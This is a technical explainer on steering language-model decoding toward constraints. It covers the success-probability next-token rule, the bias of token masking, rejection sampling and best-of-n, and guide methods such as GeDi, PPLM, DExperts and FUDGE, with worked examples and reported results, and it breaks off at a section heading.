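# Steering language model decoding toward a constraint: learned guides and sampling-based estimates

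## The task: sampling text that satisfies a constraint

Constrained generation means getting a language model to produce text that meets a condition set in advance, such as a database query that parses or a reply free of insults. One way to do this is to fine-tune the model on suitable examples, but each new condition then needs its own data and training run. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, also warn that changing the weights can reduce the model's fluency and variety. Decoding-time methods leave the weights unchanged and change only the probabilities used to choose each next word.

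A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, called the prefix, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The base model is the model that supplies these probabilities, and its weights stay fixed.

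A program can check some constraints and return yes or no, such as whether a string is valid SQL, the language of database queries, or whether every word has at most five letters. Others are scored by a classifier, a second model that reads the text and returns a number between 0 and 1. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) addresses three properties of this second kind: toxicity, sentiment and topic.

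Both kinds are conditions on the complete output, but they differ in how early a violation shows. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) calls some constraints "prefix-checkable", meaning that a generator can guarantee success by never choosing a word that immediately breaks the rule. Formality and topic are not prefix-checkable, because a neutral opening can continue into text that either satisfies or violates the constraint. Checks also differ in how much compute they need. Testing a prefix against a grammar takes little enough to do at every token, while running a half-written program on a test case usually takes too much.

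### The target distribution

Satisfying the constraint is not enough. A program that returned the same valid query every time would have a perfect record and be useless. The usual aim is to sample from the base model's own distribution over complete outputs, restricted to those that satisfy the constraint:

target probability of x = P(x) × c(x) / Z

Here P(x) is the base model's probability of output x, and c(x) is 1 if x satisfies the constraint and 0 if not. Z is the sum of P(x) × c(x) over all possible outputs, which is the probability that an output sampled from the base model satisfies the constraint. For a classifier constraint, c(x) is instead the classifier's score for x.

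With a yes-or-no constraint, this target keeps the relative probabilities of the valid outputs, so if the base model makes one valid query three times as likely as another, the target does too. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) use this property to distinguish proper conditioning from arbitrary constrained sampling. Yang and Klein show why it matters in practice with a translation example, where formal English is no use if it has lost the meaning of the Spanish original. Variety can matter as much as meaning. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) generate inputs for fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program many different files. A thousand near-copies of one valid file are little more useful for this than a single copy.

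### The next-token rule

The target is a distribution over whole outputs, but the base model produces one token at a time. Bayes' rule connects the two. Write C for the event that the finished output satisfies the constraint. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(token | prefix, C) = P(token and C | prefix) / P(C | prefix)

The numerator splits into the chance of drawing the token and the chance of success once the token is in place:

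P(token | prefix, C) = P(token | prefix) × P(C | prefix + token) / P(C | prefix)

The first factor is the probability the base model ordinarily gives the token. The second is the success probability, which is the chance that the finished output satisfies the constraint if the base model continues from the prefix plus this token. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so we don't need to compute it separately. We can multiply each token's probability by its success probability, then divide by the sum of these products so that the results sum to 1.

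Applying this rule at every step reproduces the target exactly. When we multiply the step probabilities along a complete output, the success probability in each step's numerator cancels with the denominator of the next. The product is P(x)/Z if the finished text satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise, where Z is the success probability of the empty prefix.

The success probability has a different name in almost every line of work. Weng and colleagues call it the expected attribute probability, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, who work with grammars, call it the expected future grammaticality. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) call it "future validity" in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. In the literature on sequential Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods, it is called the optimal twist, as in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*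 (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024). Work that borrows from reinforcement learning calls it a value. Some of these definitions allow any non-negative score in place of a yes or no, and the quantity is then an expected score rather than strictly a probability.

All of these names refer to a prediction of whether the finished text will satisfy the constraint. Yang and Klein describe this as the main difference between their method and earlier reweighting schemes, which evaluated whether the text so far already satisfied it.

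### A two-token example

Suppose every output has two tokens. The base model produces "a" as the first token with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2. The constraint requires the second token to be "!", which the base model produces with probability 0.1 after "a" and 0.9 after "b".

| First token | Base probability | Success probability | Product | Correct share | Share under token masking |
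|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31% | 80% |
| b | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 69% | 20% |

The products add up to Z = 0.26, so without guidance the base model satisfies the constraint about one time in four. The correct share of "a" is 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. The base model chooses "a" four times as often as "b", but most texts that begin with "a" fail, so texts that satisfy the constraint begin with "b" more than twice as often as with "a".

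Only the ratio between the two success probabilities matters. An estimator that halved both, giving 0.05 and 0.45, would still give "a" a probability of 31%. An estimator that returned the same number for both would leave the base model's distribution over the first token unchanged.

### Why the exact value is out of reach

In the example, the base model gives each success probability directly. In a real text, the success probability is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that satisfy the constraint. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to come, there are 10^100 possible continuations. A large language model offers no shortcut for computing this sum, because its prediction at each step depends on the whole prefix, and changing one early token can change every later prediction.

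Nie and colleagues prove that for arbitrary context-free grammars, the kind that describe most programming languages, computing the success probability exactly is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem in #P, a class of problems that ask how many solutions exist rather than whether one exists. The result holds even for a simple base model that draws every token independently from one fixed distribution. But when the valid outputs are few enough to list, one can score them all, as Nie and colleagues did for sets of up to 2,000 JSON strings (JSON is a standard text format for structured data).

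Methods that can't compute success probabilities exactly have to estimate them, which is harder when success is rare. Nie and colleagues bound the resulting error in the next-token distribution using total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into another (0 if they are identical, 1 if they share nothing). If no estimate is off by more than δ, and the average success probability over the permitted tokens is m, the next-token distribution is within δ/(m − δ) of the correct one. In the example, m is 0.26, so errors of up to 0.05 can shift the distribution by at most 0.24. Estimates of 0.05 and 0.95, in place of 0.1 and 0.9, reduce the share of "a" from 31% to 17%, a distance of 0.13. If the average success probability were 0.001, an error of 0.05 would be much larger than the probability itself, and the bound would give no guarantee.

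### Token masking

Token masking is the crudest estimate and the most widely used. At each step, it finds the tokens that still leave some valid completion possible, sets the probability of all others to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and samples from them. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists open-source tools and commercial services that work this way, including the OpenAI API. Masking is fast when the constraint is a grammar. In the paper's timings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it took 1.83 milliseconds per token, compared with 1.69 for unconstrained generation. It can be far too slow when the constraint is available only as a black-box check, because the whole vocabulary must be tested at every step.

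Masking sets the success probability in the next-token rule to 1 for every permitted token and 0 for the rest. In the two-token example, both "a" and "b" can still lead to "!", so the mask removes nothing at the first step and "a" keeps its 80%. At the second step, the mask permits only "!". Every output is valid, so a test that checks only validity would not detect that the proportions are wrong by 49 percentage points.

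*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker case. The base model generates five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the grammar accepts 00000 and any string that starts with 1. That makes 17 valid strings, each of which should appear with probability 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time. The only valid string that starts with 0 is 00000, so it makes up half of all outputs.

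Nie and colleagues show that masking is exact only when every permitted token has the same success probability. The error in real models depends heavily on the constraint. With Qwen3-8B and small JSON languages of 3 to 24 valid strings, they measured total variation distances from the target of 0.17 to 0.68, which are large enough to worry about. On balanced brackets, 16 symbols long and at most three levels deep, the distance was 0.996, so the masked outputs had almost nothing in common with the target. The model produces a valid bracket string only about once in ten million attempts, so this result is better read as a stress test than as a forecast for everyday use.

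The bias can arise when a prefix is likely because a forbidden output begins with it. The sampler chooses the prefix, the mask then blocks the forbidden output, and the sampler ends up producing an improbable valid text that begins the same way. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) relates the possible size of the bias to the probability that the model assigns to outputs outside the allowed set.

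Masking can produce odd text. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, asked a model to continue "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters. Masking gave "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg…". Each token was legal when the sampler drew it, but by the time the limit restricted the next token, the sentence had no natural continuation. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that masking can also cause endless repetition, more often with smaller models, and that penalizing repeated tokens leaves the underlying distortion in place. Masking can also fail to satisfy the constraint. Dang and colleagues describe a decoder that keeps opening braces, each one legal, until it reaches the length limit with none of them closed.

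Drawing more samples does not reduce the error from masking, because the error is a bias, not noise. In fuzzing experiments by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the gap between masked samples and the target did not shrink however many samples they drew. The masked files also exercised less of the code under test than files from a sampler closer to the target.

### Rejection sampling and best-of-n

Two simple baselines apply the constraint only after the output is finished. Rejection sampling draws complete outputs from the base model until one satisfies the constraint. The accepted outputs follow the target distribution exactly. Out of 100 draws in the two-token example, about 80 begin with "a", of which about 8 pass, and about 20 begin with "b", of which about 18 pass. The share of accepted outputs that begin with "a" is therefore 8 out of 26, which is the correct 31%. The same method works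 with a classifier score if the program accepts each output with a probability equal to its score.

Rejection sampling can be slow. Each draw succeeds with probability Z, so an accepted output takes 1/Z tries on average, which is a manageable 3.8 or so in the example. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the database engine SQLite, in a prescribed grammar, and 2 of 500 samples were valid. At that rate of 0.4%, the model must generate about 250 complete scripts for each usable one, though this figure is rough because it rests on only two successes. There is little reason to use a more complex method when rejection sampling is fast enough, and researchers still use it as the reference for measuring faster methods when it is slow but feasible.

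Best-of-n draws a fixed number n of complete outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, or any one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − Z)^n, which in the example is 70% for n = 4 and 95% for n = 10. At Z = 0.004, ten draws produce a valid output only about 4% of the time.

With a graded score, best-of-n also doesn't sample from the target distribution. If the base model has only two possible outputs, equally likely and with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the target distribution gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Best-of-4 returns the higher-scoring output unless all four draws miss it, so it returns that output 94% of the time, and a larger n pushes the figure toward 100%. Someone who wants the single best answer may prefer this, but someone who wants the base model's natural variety will not.

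Both baselines ignore errors that are already visible in a prefix. A query that goes wrong in its third token is still generated to the end before it is checked. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives this as its main objection to reranking finished samples, since it can greatly increase the number of samples needed to find a good valid one.

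### How tests score a method

Four measures recur in published comparisons.

- Success rate is the share of outputs that satisfy the constraint.
- Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under some language model, so that a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.
- Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in the outputs divided by the total number of words, and a low value means repetition.
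- Compute per token is the time or the number of model runs that each generated token costs, often as a multiple of the unsteered base model.

Each of these four measures can mislead on its own. For toxicity, Weng and colleagues draw 25 continuations per prompt and report the highest score for each prompt, averaged over prompts, along with how often at least one continuation scores above 0.5. This is a much harsher test than the toxicity of a typical output. They also caution against reading very low perplexity as good writing, since repetitive text is easy to predict. A method that steers away from some of the base model's likely outputs should raise perplexity slightly. Compute per token understates the work done by any method that discards drafts, unless the count includes the discarded tokens. None of the four captures distance from the target distribution, so masking can do well on all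 of them and still return "a" 80% of the time.

### Three ways to approximate the success probability

One approach is to train a predictor, or guide, to make the estimate from a prefix. In the two-token example, the guide would be trained on many finished texts, each labelled as a success or a failure, and would learn that those beginning with "a" seldom succeed. FUDGE trains a classifier on prefixes, while GeDi compares how well a prefix fits a desired and an undesired label. The training happens before generation starts, but a new constraint usually requires a new guide.

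Sampling-based estimates need no training. For example, a program can continue the prefix "a" fifty times and count how often "!" follows. Each continuation is called a rollout. Sequential Monte Carlo instead extends several partial texts in parallel and replaces the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones. Both methods have to repeat their sampling for every request, and their estimates get noisy when few samples satisfy the constraint.

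Another approach replaces the base model, for the forecast only, with a model simple enough to make the sum over continuations manageable. Weng and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, which summarises the text so far in one of a limited number of hidden states, so a computer can add up the futures state by state without listing them. The base model still proposes the tokens. The sum is exact for the hidden Markov model but only an approximation for the base model, so the quality of the steering depends on how closely the first matches the second.

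Much of the published criticism of each approach comes from advocates of another. Weng and colleagues argue that trained guides and sampling both work poorly for rare properties, because the guides have too few examples to learn from and the sampling estimates have high variance. Özgü and colleagues, who train a small predictor on the internal state of a grammar parser, object that imitating a language model's whole output distribution is resource-intensive and limits which constraints can be expressed.

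## Guides built from class-conditional language models: GeDi

A class-conditional language model generates text given a label, such as "positive" or "toxic". When such a model is fine-tuned on a small labelled collection, the text it generates tends to resemble that collection. GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", instead generates text from a large base model and uses a small class-conditional model as a guide. It uses the guide's probabilities to work out which next tokens make the desired label more likely. Krause and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, and later work has varied both the guide and the formula.

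### One decoding step

The guide is an ordinary language model trained on texts that each begin with a label. If the prefix is "The service was" and the desired label is "positive", one decoding step goes as follows.

1. The base model reads the prefix and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The guide reads the same prefix twice, once after the label "positive" and once after "negative". Each pass returns its own probability for every token.
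3. For each token, the program multiplies the guide's probability of the prefix by its probability of the token, separately under each label. This gives two likelihoods for the extended text, L₊ and L₋.
4. Bayes' rule turns the two likelihoods into the probability of the desired label, called the posterior.
5. The program multiplies the base model's probabilities by these posteriors, rescales them to sum to 1 and draws a token.

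In the fourth step, with π₊ and π₋ for the share of texts assumed to carry each label, the rule is

posterior = π₊L₊ / (π₊L₊ + π₋L₋)

A token might have probability 0.02 under "positive" and 0.005 under "negative". If the two labels are equally common and fit the prefix equally well, the posterior for "positive" is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. For a token with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, it is 0.4.

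A classifier that returns one score per text has to process the prefix again with each candidate token attached, so 50,000 candidates need 50,000 calls. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) describes how this computation forces such methods to consider only a short list of likely tokens. GeDi needs only two guide passes per step, whatever the vocabulary size, because a language model returns a probability for every token in one pass.

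### The exponent, length normalization and the filter

Multiplying by the posterior once often changes little. Call the token with the posterior of 0.8 A and the one with 0.4 B, and suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.01 and B a probability of 0.3. The posterior favours A by a factor of only 2, while the base model favours B by a factor of 30. GeDi therefore raises the posterior to a power ω, the steering exponent:

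steered probability ∝ base probability × posterior^ω

| ω | Posterior factor in favour of A | A's probability relative to B's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/15 |
| 5 | 32 | about 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about 36 million |

Krause and colleagues recommend a setting of 30, which looks unreasonable in this table but is workable because of a second change to the formula. Plain Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from every token so far, so over a long text the posterior becomes almost exactly 0 or 1. If each of 100 tokens fits the desired label just 1.1 times as well as the other, the combined ratio is about 13,800 to 1. If the next token fits the undesired label four times as well, the posterior for the desired label is still above 0.999, so the guide scores that token almost the same as a harmless one.

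GeDi counters this by dividing the evidence by the length of the text. With equally common labels, the formula becomes

posterior = L₊^(α/t) / (L₊^(α/t) + L₋^(α/t))

where t is the number of tokens, including the candidate, and α is a scale factor learned in training. The posterior now depends on the average evidence per token. If A or B is the twentieth token, the first nineteen are neutral and α is 1, their posteriors are 0.517 and 0.495 instead of 0.8 and 0.4. Raised to the power 30, that small gap favours A by a factor of about 3.8, not a billion. The same arithmetic makes ω hard to carry over from one setting to another, since its effect depends on α and on how much text there is already. At the hundredth token, the factor is only about 1.3.

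A filter then ranks the tokens by posterior and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their steered probabilities add up to a threshold ρ. It also keeps every token whose posterior exceeds a second threshold, τ, because such a token is already likely enough to lead to the right label. All other tokens get a probability of zero. The recommended settings, 0.2 for ρ and 0.8 for τ, are aggressive. They can remove even a neutral word that the base model ranks as most likely, if the tokens with higher posteriors hold a fifth of the steered probability.

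### Training the guide

The standard way to train a class-conditional model is to minimize the generative loss, the average negative log-probability of each token given the label and the tokens before it. This teaches the model to write, but most of the loss comes from words that are equally common under both labels, so there is little pressure to get the difference between the labels right. GeDi depends on exactly that difference. Krause and colleagues therefore add a discriminative loss, the negative log of the posterior that the guide gives to the true label of a whole training text:

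total loss = λ × generative loss + (1 − λ) × discriminative loss

With λ at 1, the guide is an ordinary class-conditional language model. Lower values put more weight on classifying well. Some of the generative loss is still needed, because a guide trained only to classify complete texts could do that well even if its next-token probabilities made no sense.

### What the posterior estimates

The success probability in the next-token rule assumes that the base model continues the text. GeDi's posterior also forecasts the final label, but it is the chance that a text with this beginning has the desired label in the guide's training data. If a guide is trained on film reviews where "The plot was" appears mostly in complaints, it will give those words a low posterior for "positive". But the base model may be halfway through a novel about a conspiracy, where the same words don't indicate sentiment.

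Even a guide trained perfectly on the base model's own outputs can be wrong if it assumes the wrong share of successes. In the earlier two-token example, about 31% of successes and 97% of failures begin with "a", and only 26% of outputs succeed. A guide that treats success and failure as equally common gives a posterior probability of success of 0.24 for "a" and 0.96 for "b", instead of the correct 0.1 and 0.9. The steered share of "a" is then 50% instead of 31%. Raising ω to 2 overcorrects, lowering the share to 20%.

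Length normalization and the exponent take the posterior further from a probability. After normalization, it is a score for ranking tokens whose scale depends on α and t, so a value of 0.52 doesn't mean that 52% of such texts turn out positive. The exponent also changes the target distribution. If a posterior were the chance that one judge accepts the text, its thirtieth power would be the chance that thirty independent judges all accept it. A sampler with that target concentrates on texts that show the label unmistakably and loses much of what the base model would otherwise have written. That may suit someone who wants no insults at all, but the samples no longer follow the base model's distribution conditioned on the label.

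### PPLM, the gradient-based rival

When GeDi appeared, the leading method was the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), introduced by Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). PPLM works by changing the base model's internal state. A transformer, the kind of network behind these language models, stores numbers called keys and values for every token it has read, and its later predictions depend on the past only through them. PPLM attaches a small classifier to the model's internal state and calculates the gradient, the direction to move the stored numbers to raise the classifier's score for the desired label. It moves them slightly in that direction, repeats this 3 to 10 times, and then runs the model forward again to get a new distribution for the next token.

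The method is attractive because the classifier needs little or no training. It can be a single layer with roughly 1,000 parameters per attribute, or a list of words about a topic, which needs no training. But following the gradient can lead to states that score well and produce nonsense. To guard against this, Dathathri and colleagues penalize each update for moving the next-token distribution away from the original. They also draw the token from a weighted geometric mean of the modified and unmodified distributions, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the modified one. They can also generate several samples, discard the repetitive ones and keep the one that the classifier scores highest.

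PPLM is slow because it makes many forward and backward passes through the large model, and it can't steer a model available only through an interface that returns token probabilities.

### The original tests

Krause and colleagues steered GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with a guide of 345 million. They measured the time per generated token:

| Method | Seconds per token | Relative to unguided |
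|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, unguided | 0.060 | 1 |
| GPT2-XL with GeDi | 0.095 | 1.6 |
| GPT2-XL with PPLM | 3.116 | 52 |

GeDi was thus about 33 times as fast as PPLM. Its overhead is modest only because the guide is small. Two passes of a 345-million-parameter model take a little under half the computation of one pass of GPT2-XL. If the guide were as large as the base model, each step would take roughly three times the computation of an unguided step.

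The sentiment experiment tested whether a guide could steer sentiment without also imposing the style of its training text. The guide had learned sentiment from IMDb film reviews, but the prompts were passages from books. Human raters scored how positive each continuation was and how much it resembled a book. GeDi shifted sentiment the furthest in both directions, and its samples stayed about as book-like as unguided text. When the class-conditional model generated text by itself, the output drifted toward film reviews. The output of CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter class-conditional model that learned sentiment from Amazon reviews, drifted toward product reviews.

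The difference comes from Bayes' rule. A word such as "film" is common in both good and bad reviews, so it has similar probabilities under the two labels and a posterior near 0.5. GeDi therefore barely changes its probability, whereas a model that generates directly from one label reproduces everything that was common in its training texts.

Human raters found GPT2-XL's text significantly less toxic with GeDi guidance than without it, with no loss of linguistic quality. Krause and colleagues also trained a guide on four news topics and found that it could steer text toward new topics given only a keyword. These are the developers' own results, and not all of them have held up. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) re-evaluated twelve systems, including GeDi, PPLM and DExperts, and in most cases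 reported worse results than the original papers.

### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, keep the two contrasting language models but drop Bayes' rule. They fine-tune one small model, the expert, on desirable text and another, the anti-expert, on undesirable text. At each step, the probability of a token is

steered probability ∝ base probability × (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^β

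where β sets the strength (the paper writes it as α). In practice, the program adds and subtracts logits, the raw scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. With the numbers used above for A and B, the ratios are 4 and 0.67, so at a β of 2 the formula favours A by a factor of 36.

DExperts treats good tokens differently from GeDi, although the formulas are similar. GeDi's posterior can't exceed 1. If a third token is 400 times as likely under the desired label as under the other, its posterior is 0.9975, only 1.25 times that of A. DExperts would favour it over A by a factor of 100, before any exponent. So GeDi mainly suppresses tokens that point to the wrong label, while DExperts also promotes those that point strongly to the right one. DExperts uses only the current token's ratio, so it keeps no running total over the prefix and needs no length normalization. This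 ratio measures how much the token changes the odds of the label, not the probability of success.

Without a limit, the experts could promote tokens that are implausible under the base model. DExperts therefore restricts the choice to the base model's most likely tokens before it applies the ratio.

Liu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that combining the probabilities directly steers better than using them to estimate a class. The two methods take about the same time. For continuations of up to 20 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a model half the size of GPT2-XL, they measured generation times of 0.094 seconds without guidance, 0.240 with DExperts using medium-sized experts, 0.276 with GeDi and 25.39 with PPLM. GeDi took almost three times as long as the base model here, compared with 1.6 times in its original test, partly because the guide is larger relative to the model it steers.

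Fine-tuning an anti-expert on about 650 toxic comments, which took three minutes on one GPU, lowered toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. The method also doesn't require a copy of the base model. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

### Failures and their symptoms

**Domain leakage.** The contrast between labels cancels only what the two sets of training texts have in common. If the toxic examples come from a gaming forum and the harmless ones from an encyclopedia, the guide will learn to suppress gaming vocabulary along with insults. The generated text then changes subject or genre when only its tone should change. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by training their non-toxic expert on comments from the same source as the toxic ones. In their tests, sentiment experts trained on film reviews and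 used alone, without the contrast, tended to turn every continuation toward films, and their perplexity was about 65, compared with 29 for the base model.

A guide can also fail on text unlike its training data without any obvious sign. *CoGate* (2026), a paper on steering models toward secure code, points out that the ratio of a token's probabilities under the two labels shows how strongly the guide favors the token, but not whether the guide is reliable at that step. Probabilities of 0.00002 and 0.000005 give the same posterior of 0.8 as 0.02 and 0.005, but with the first pair the token is very unlikely under either label, and the ratio may be little more than noise.

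If the exponent ω is too high for the task, GeDi over-steers, and the output clearly fits the label but reads badly or ignores the prompt. In tests by Liu and colleagues, steering toward negative sentiment with GeDi raised perplexity from 29 to 84, while DExperts with large experts reached 46. On prompts that the base model nearly always continued positively, human raters found the two methods close in sentiment control, but GeDi's text was much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. Some of GeDi's added perplexity may come from the penalty on repeated tokens in its recommended settings, which also pushes the text away from the base model's most likely tokens. To choose ω, one can generate samples at several values, plot label accuracy against perplexity, and stop where further steering greatly reduces fluency for little gain in accuracy. Liu and colleagues chose β for DExperts this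 way.

High perplexity can also come with poor control, and then raising ω is unlikely to help. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, ran GeDi as a baseline on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o judging the output. On politeness, which had three possible labels, GeDi's text matched the intended label only 22% of the time, at a perplexity of 52. Prompting the model reached 57% at a perplexity of 19. On reading level, GeDi scored 39%, not far above the third expected from guessing. An and colleagues were promoting their own method and had less reason to tune GeDi than its developers did, but their results give no evidence that GeDi's settings transfer to newer models and finer distinctions without further work.

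The guide receives the desired label only as a short piece of text at the start of its input. *LaPA²* (2025) argues that this signal weakens as the text grows, because the model spreads its attention over more tokens. Length normalization adds to the effect, since each new token counts for less. The likely result is a text that starts in the right style and drifts back to the base model's style. Samples can also stop too soon, because the guide reweights the end token like any other. Krause and colleagues corrected this problem with a bias term.

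**Mismatched tokenizers.** GeDi and DExperts multiply probabilities token by token, so the guide and the base model must divide text into the same tokens. If one model treats "unhappy" as one token and the other splits it into "un" and "happy", there is no matching pair of probabilities to multiply. If the vocabularies differ in size, the program usually stops with an error. If the sizes match but the entries don't, the program reweights the wrong words and the output looks like gibberish.

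This ties each guide to one family of base models, so a new family previously required a new guide. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, a unit common to all text. The paper uses the DExperts formula to steer Llama 3.1 8B with two versions of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which has a different tokenizer. Only one of the two versions was trained to follow instructions.

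### Later variants

Much of the work since 2021 has tried to reduce the training the guide needs. *Air-Decoding* (2023) leaves a GPT-2 model frozen and trains only a short sequence of vectors for each label, which the model processes before the text. It then uses the two resulting class-conditional models in the same Bayes formula. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022) runs a single language model, with no trained guide, on two contexts written to exhibit the desired and the undesired attribute, and compares the probabilities.

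The DExperts formula has uses beyond style and toxicity. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies it to testing forecasts on historical data, where a model's training data may already include what happened next. The difference between two small models trained on different data sets shifts the large model toward what it would have produced if trained on the second set. Even trigram models, which predict each token from the two before it and add almost no computing time, performed well as the small pair.

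*GenARM* (2024) also uses a language model as its guide, but trains it on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, instead of labelled texts. The guide's log-probability for each token serves as a reward, and training adjusts these rewards so that their sum is higher for the preferred response. As with GeDi, one pass scores every possible next token, but GenARM learns from judgments of complete responses. The FUDGE classifier, which appeared a few months after GeDi, also learns from the outcome of the finished text.

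## Guides trained to predict the outcome from a prefix: FUDGE and value functions

FUDGE, short for "Future Discriminators for Generation", trains a classifier to estimate the success probability directly from a prefix, whereas GeDi derives it from two labels. Later work borrowed the name "value function" for such a predictor, and other ways to train it, from reinforcement learning.

### Labelling prefixes by how the text ends

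Yang and Klein build and use the guide in five steps.

1. Collect complete texts and label each one as a success or a failure.
2. Cut each text after its first token, its second and so on, and give every one of these prefixes the label of the complete text.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the prefix.
4. During generation, take the base model's 200 most likely next tokens, attach each to the current prefix and run the classifier on all 200 results.
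5. Multiply each token's base probability by the classifier's output, rescale the products to sum to 1 and draw a token.

The second step gives many prefixes a label that their own words don't justify. "Thank you for" is labeled informal if the sentence later ends in slang. But the training data also contains formal sentences that start with the same words, so the classifier minimizes its error by predicting the proportion that are informal. In the two-token example, 1,000 samples from the base model would include about 800 that begin with "a", of which about 80 succeed. The best prediction for "a" is therefore 0.1, which is its success probability.

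A classifier trained only on complete texts would treat "a" and "b" as finished outputs and score both near zero, because neither contains the required "!". It would therefore not steer the first token. In one of the published poems, a line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. "Clear" already fitted the rhyme after seven syllables, but FUDGE, which is trained on prefixes, produced "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

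The limit of 200 candidates saves time, but a token outside the list can't be chosen even if it would help. In a test on topic control, raising the limit from 100 to 200 and then 400 increased the success score from 0.54 to 0.59 and then 0.61, so little seems to be lost at 200. The classifiers were small recurrent networks (LSTMs). They need the same tokenizer as the base model, but no access to its internal state.

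### Several constraints at once

If two constraints are independent given the prefix, the probability of satisfying both is the product of their individual probabilities. A decoder can then use a separately trained guide for each constraint and add the guides' log-probabilities to the base model's.

When constraints are related, multiplying their probabilities can rank tokens wrongly. Suppose that after token X, each of two constraints has a 50% chance of being satisfied, and they always succeed or fail together. The chance of satisfying both is 50%, but the product is 25%. After token Y, each has a 60% chance and they are independent, so the product of 36% is correct. The sampler will favour Y, although X is more likely to satisfy both constraints.

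Every extra guide also adds computation, because each separate value model needs its own forward pass at every step. *Merge and Guide* (2025) avoids this by merging the value models' parameters into a single model before decoding.

### The couplet test

In the hardest of the original experiments, the model had to complete the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, given the couplet's first line. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, with every second one stressed), rhyme with the first and end a sentence. A rule-based program checked all three conditions.

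Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from the base model, GPT2-Medium, as training data. They cut out passages of roughly 10 to 30 syllables and removed up to ten syllables from the end of each. One guide learned to predict from the remaining words whether the whole passage was iambic. The other two also received the number of missing syllables, and predicted the final rhyme sound and whether the passage ended a sentence. The training set contained essentially no correct couplets. Splitting the constraint into three probably made it learnable, since each property is far more common alone than combined with the others.

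| Method | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium, unsteered | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuned GPT2-Medium | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 | 0.74 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 | 0.78 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 | 0.79 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 | 0.81 |

Grammaticality here is the average probability that a separate classifier gives to a line being grammatical. Shakespeare's modest scores show how narrow the measures are. About a fifth of his lines contain a word missing from the checker's pronouncing dictionary, and the fluency models were built for modern English.

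FUDGE succeeded twice as often as fine-tuning. PPLM, which steers by changing the base model's internal state, failed every time. Its predictors of metre and rhyme were very poor, and Yang and Klein suspect that this information is hard to extract from the model's last layer. Most of FUDGE's failures happened because it missed the rhyme, didn't end the sentence on the tenth syllable, or was given a first line whose last word was not in the dictionary.

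The rise in perplexity from 44.3 to 70.9 is hard to interpret because lines that rhyme and scan are improbable under GPT-2. Even a perfect sampler would have raised perplexity, and the experiment can't separate that unavoidable increase from the effect of errors in the guides. The experiment also had no best-of-n baseline. Zero successes in 154 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and at that rate 50 unsteered drafts would contain at least one correct line more than half the time.

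### Topic and formality

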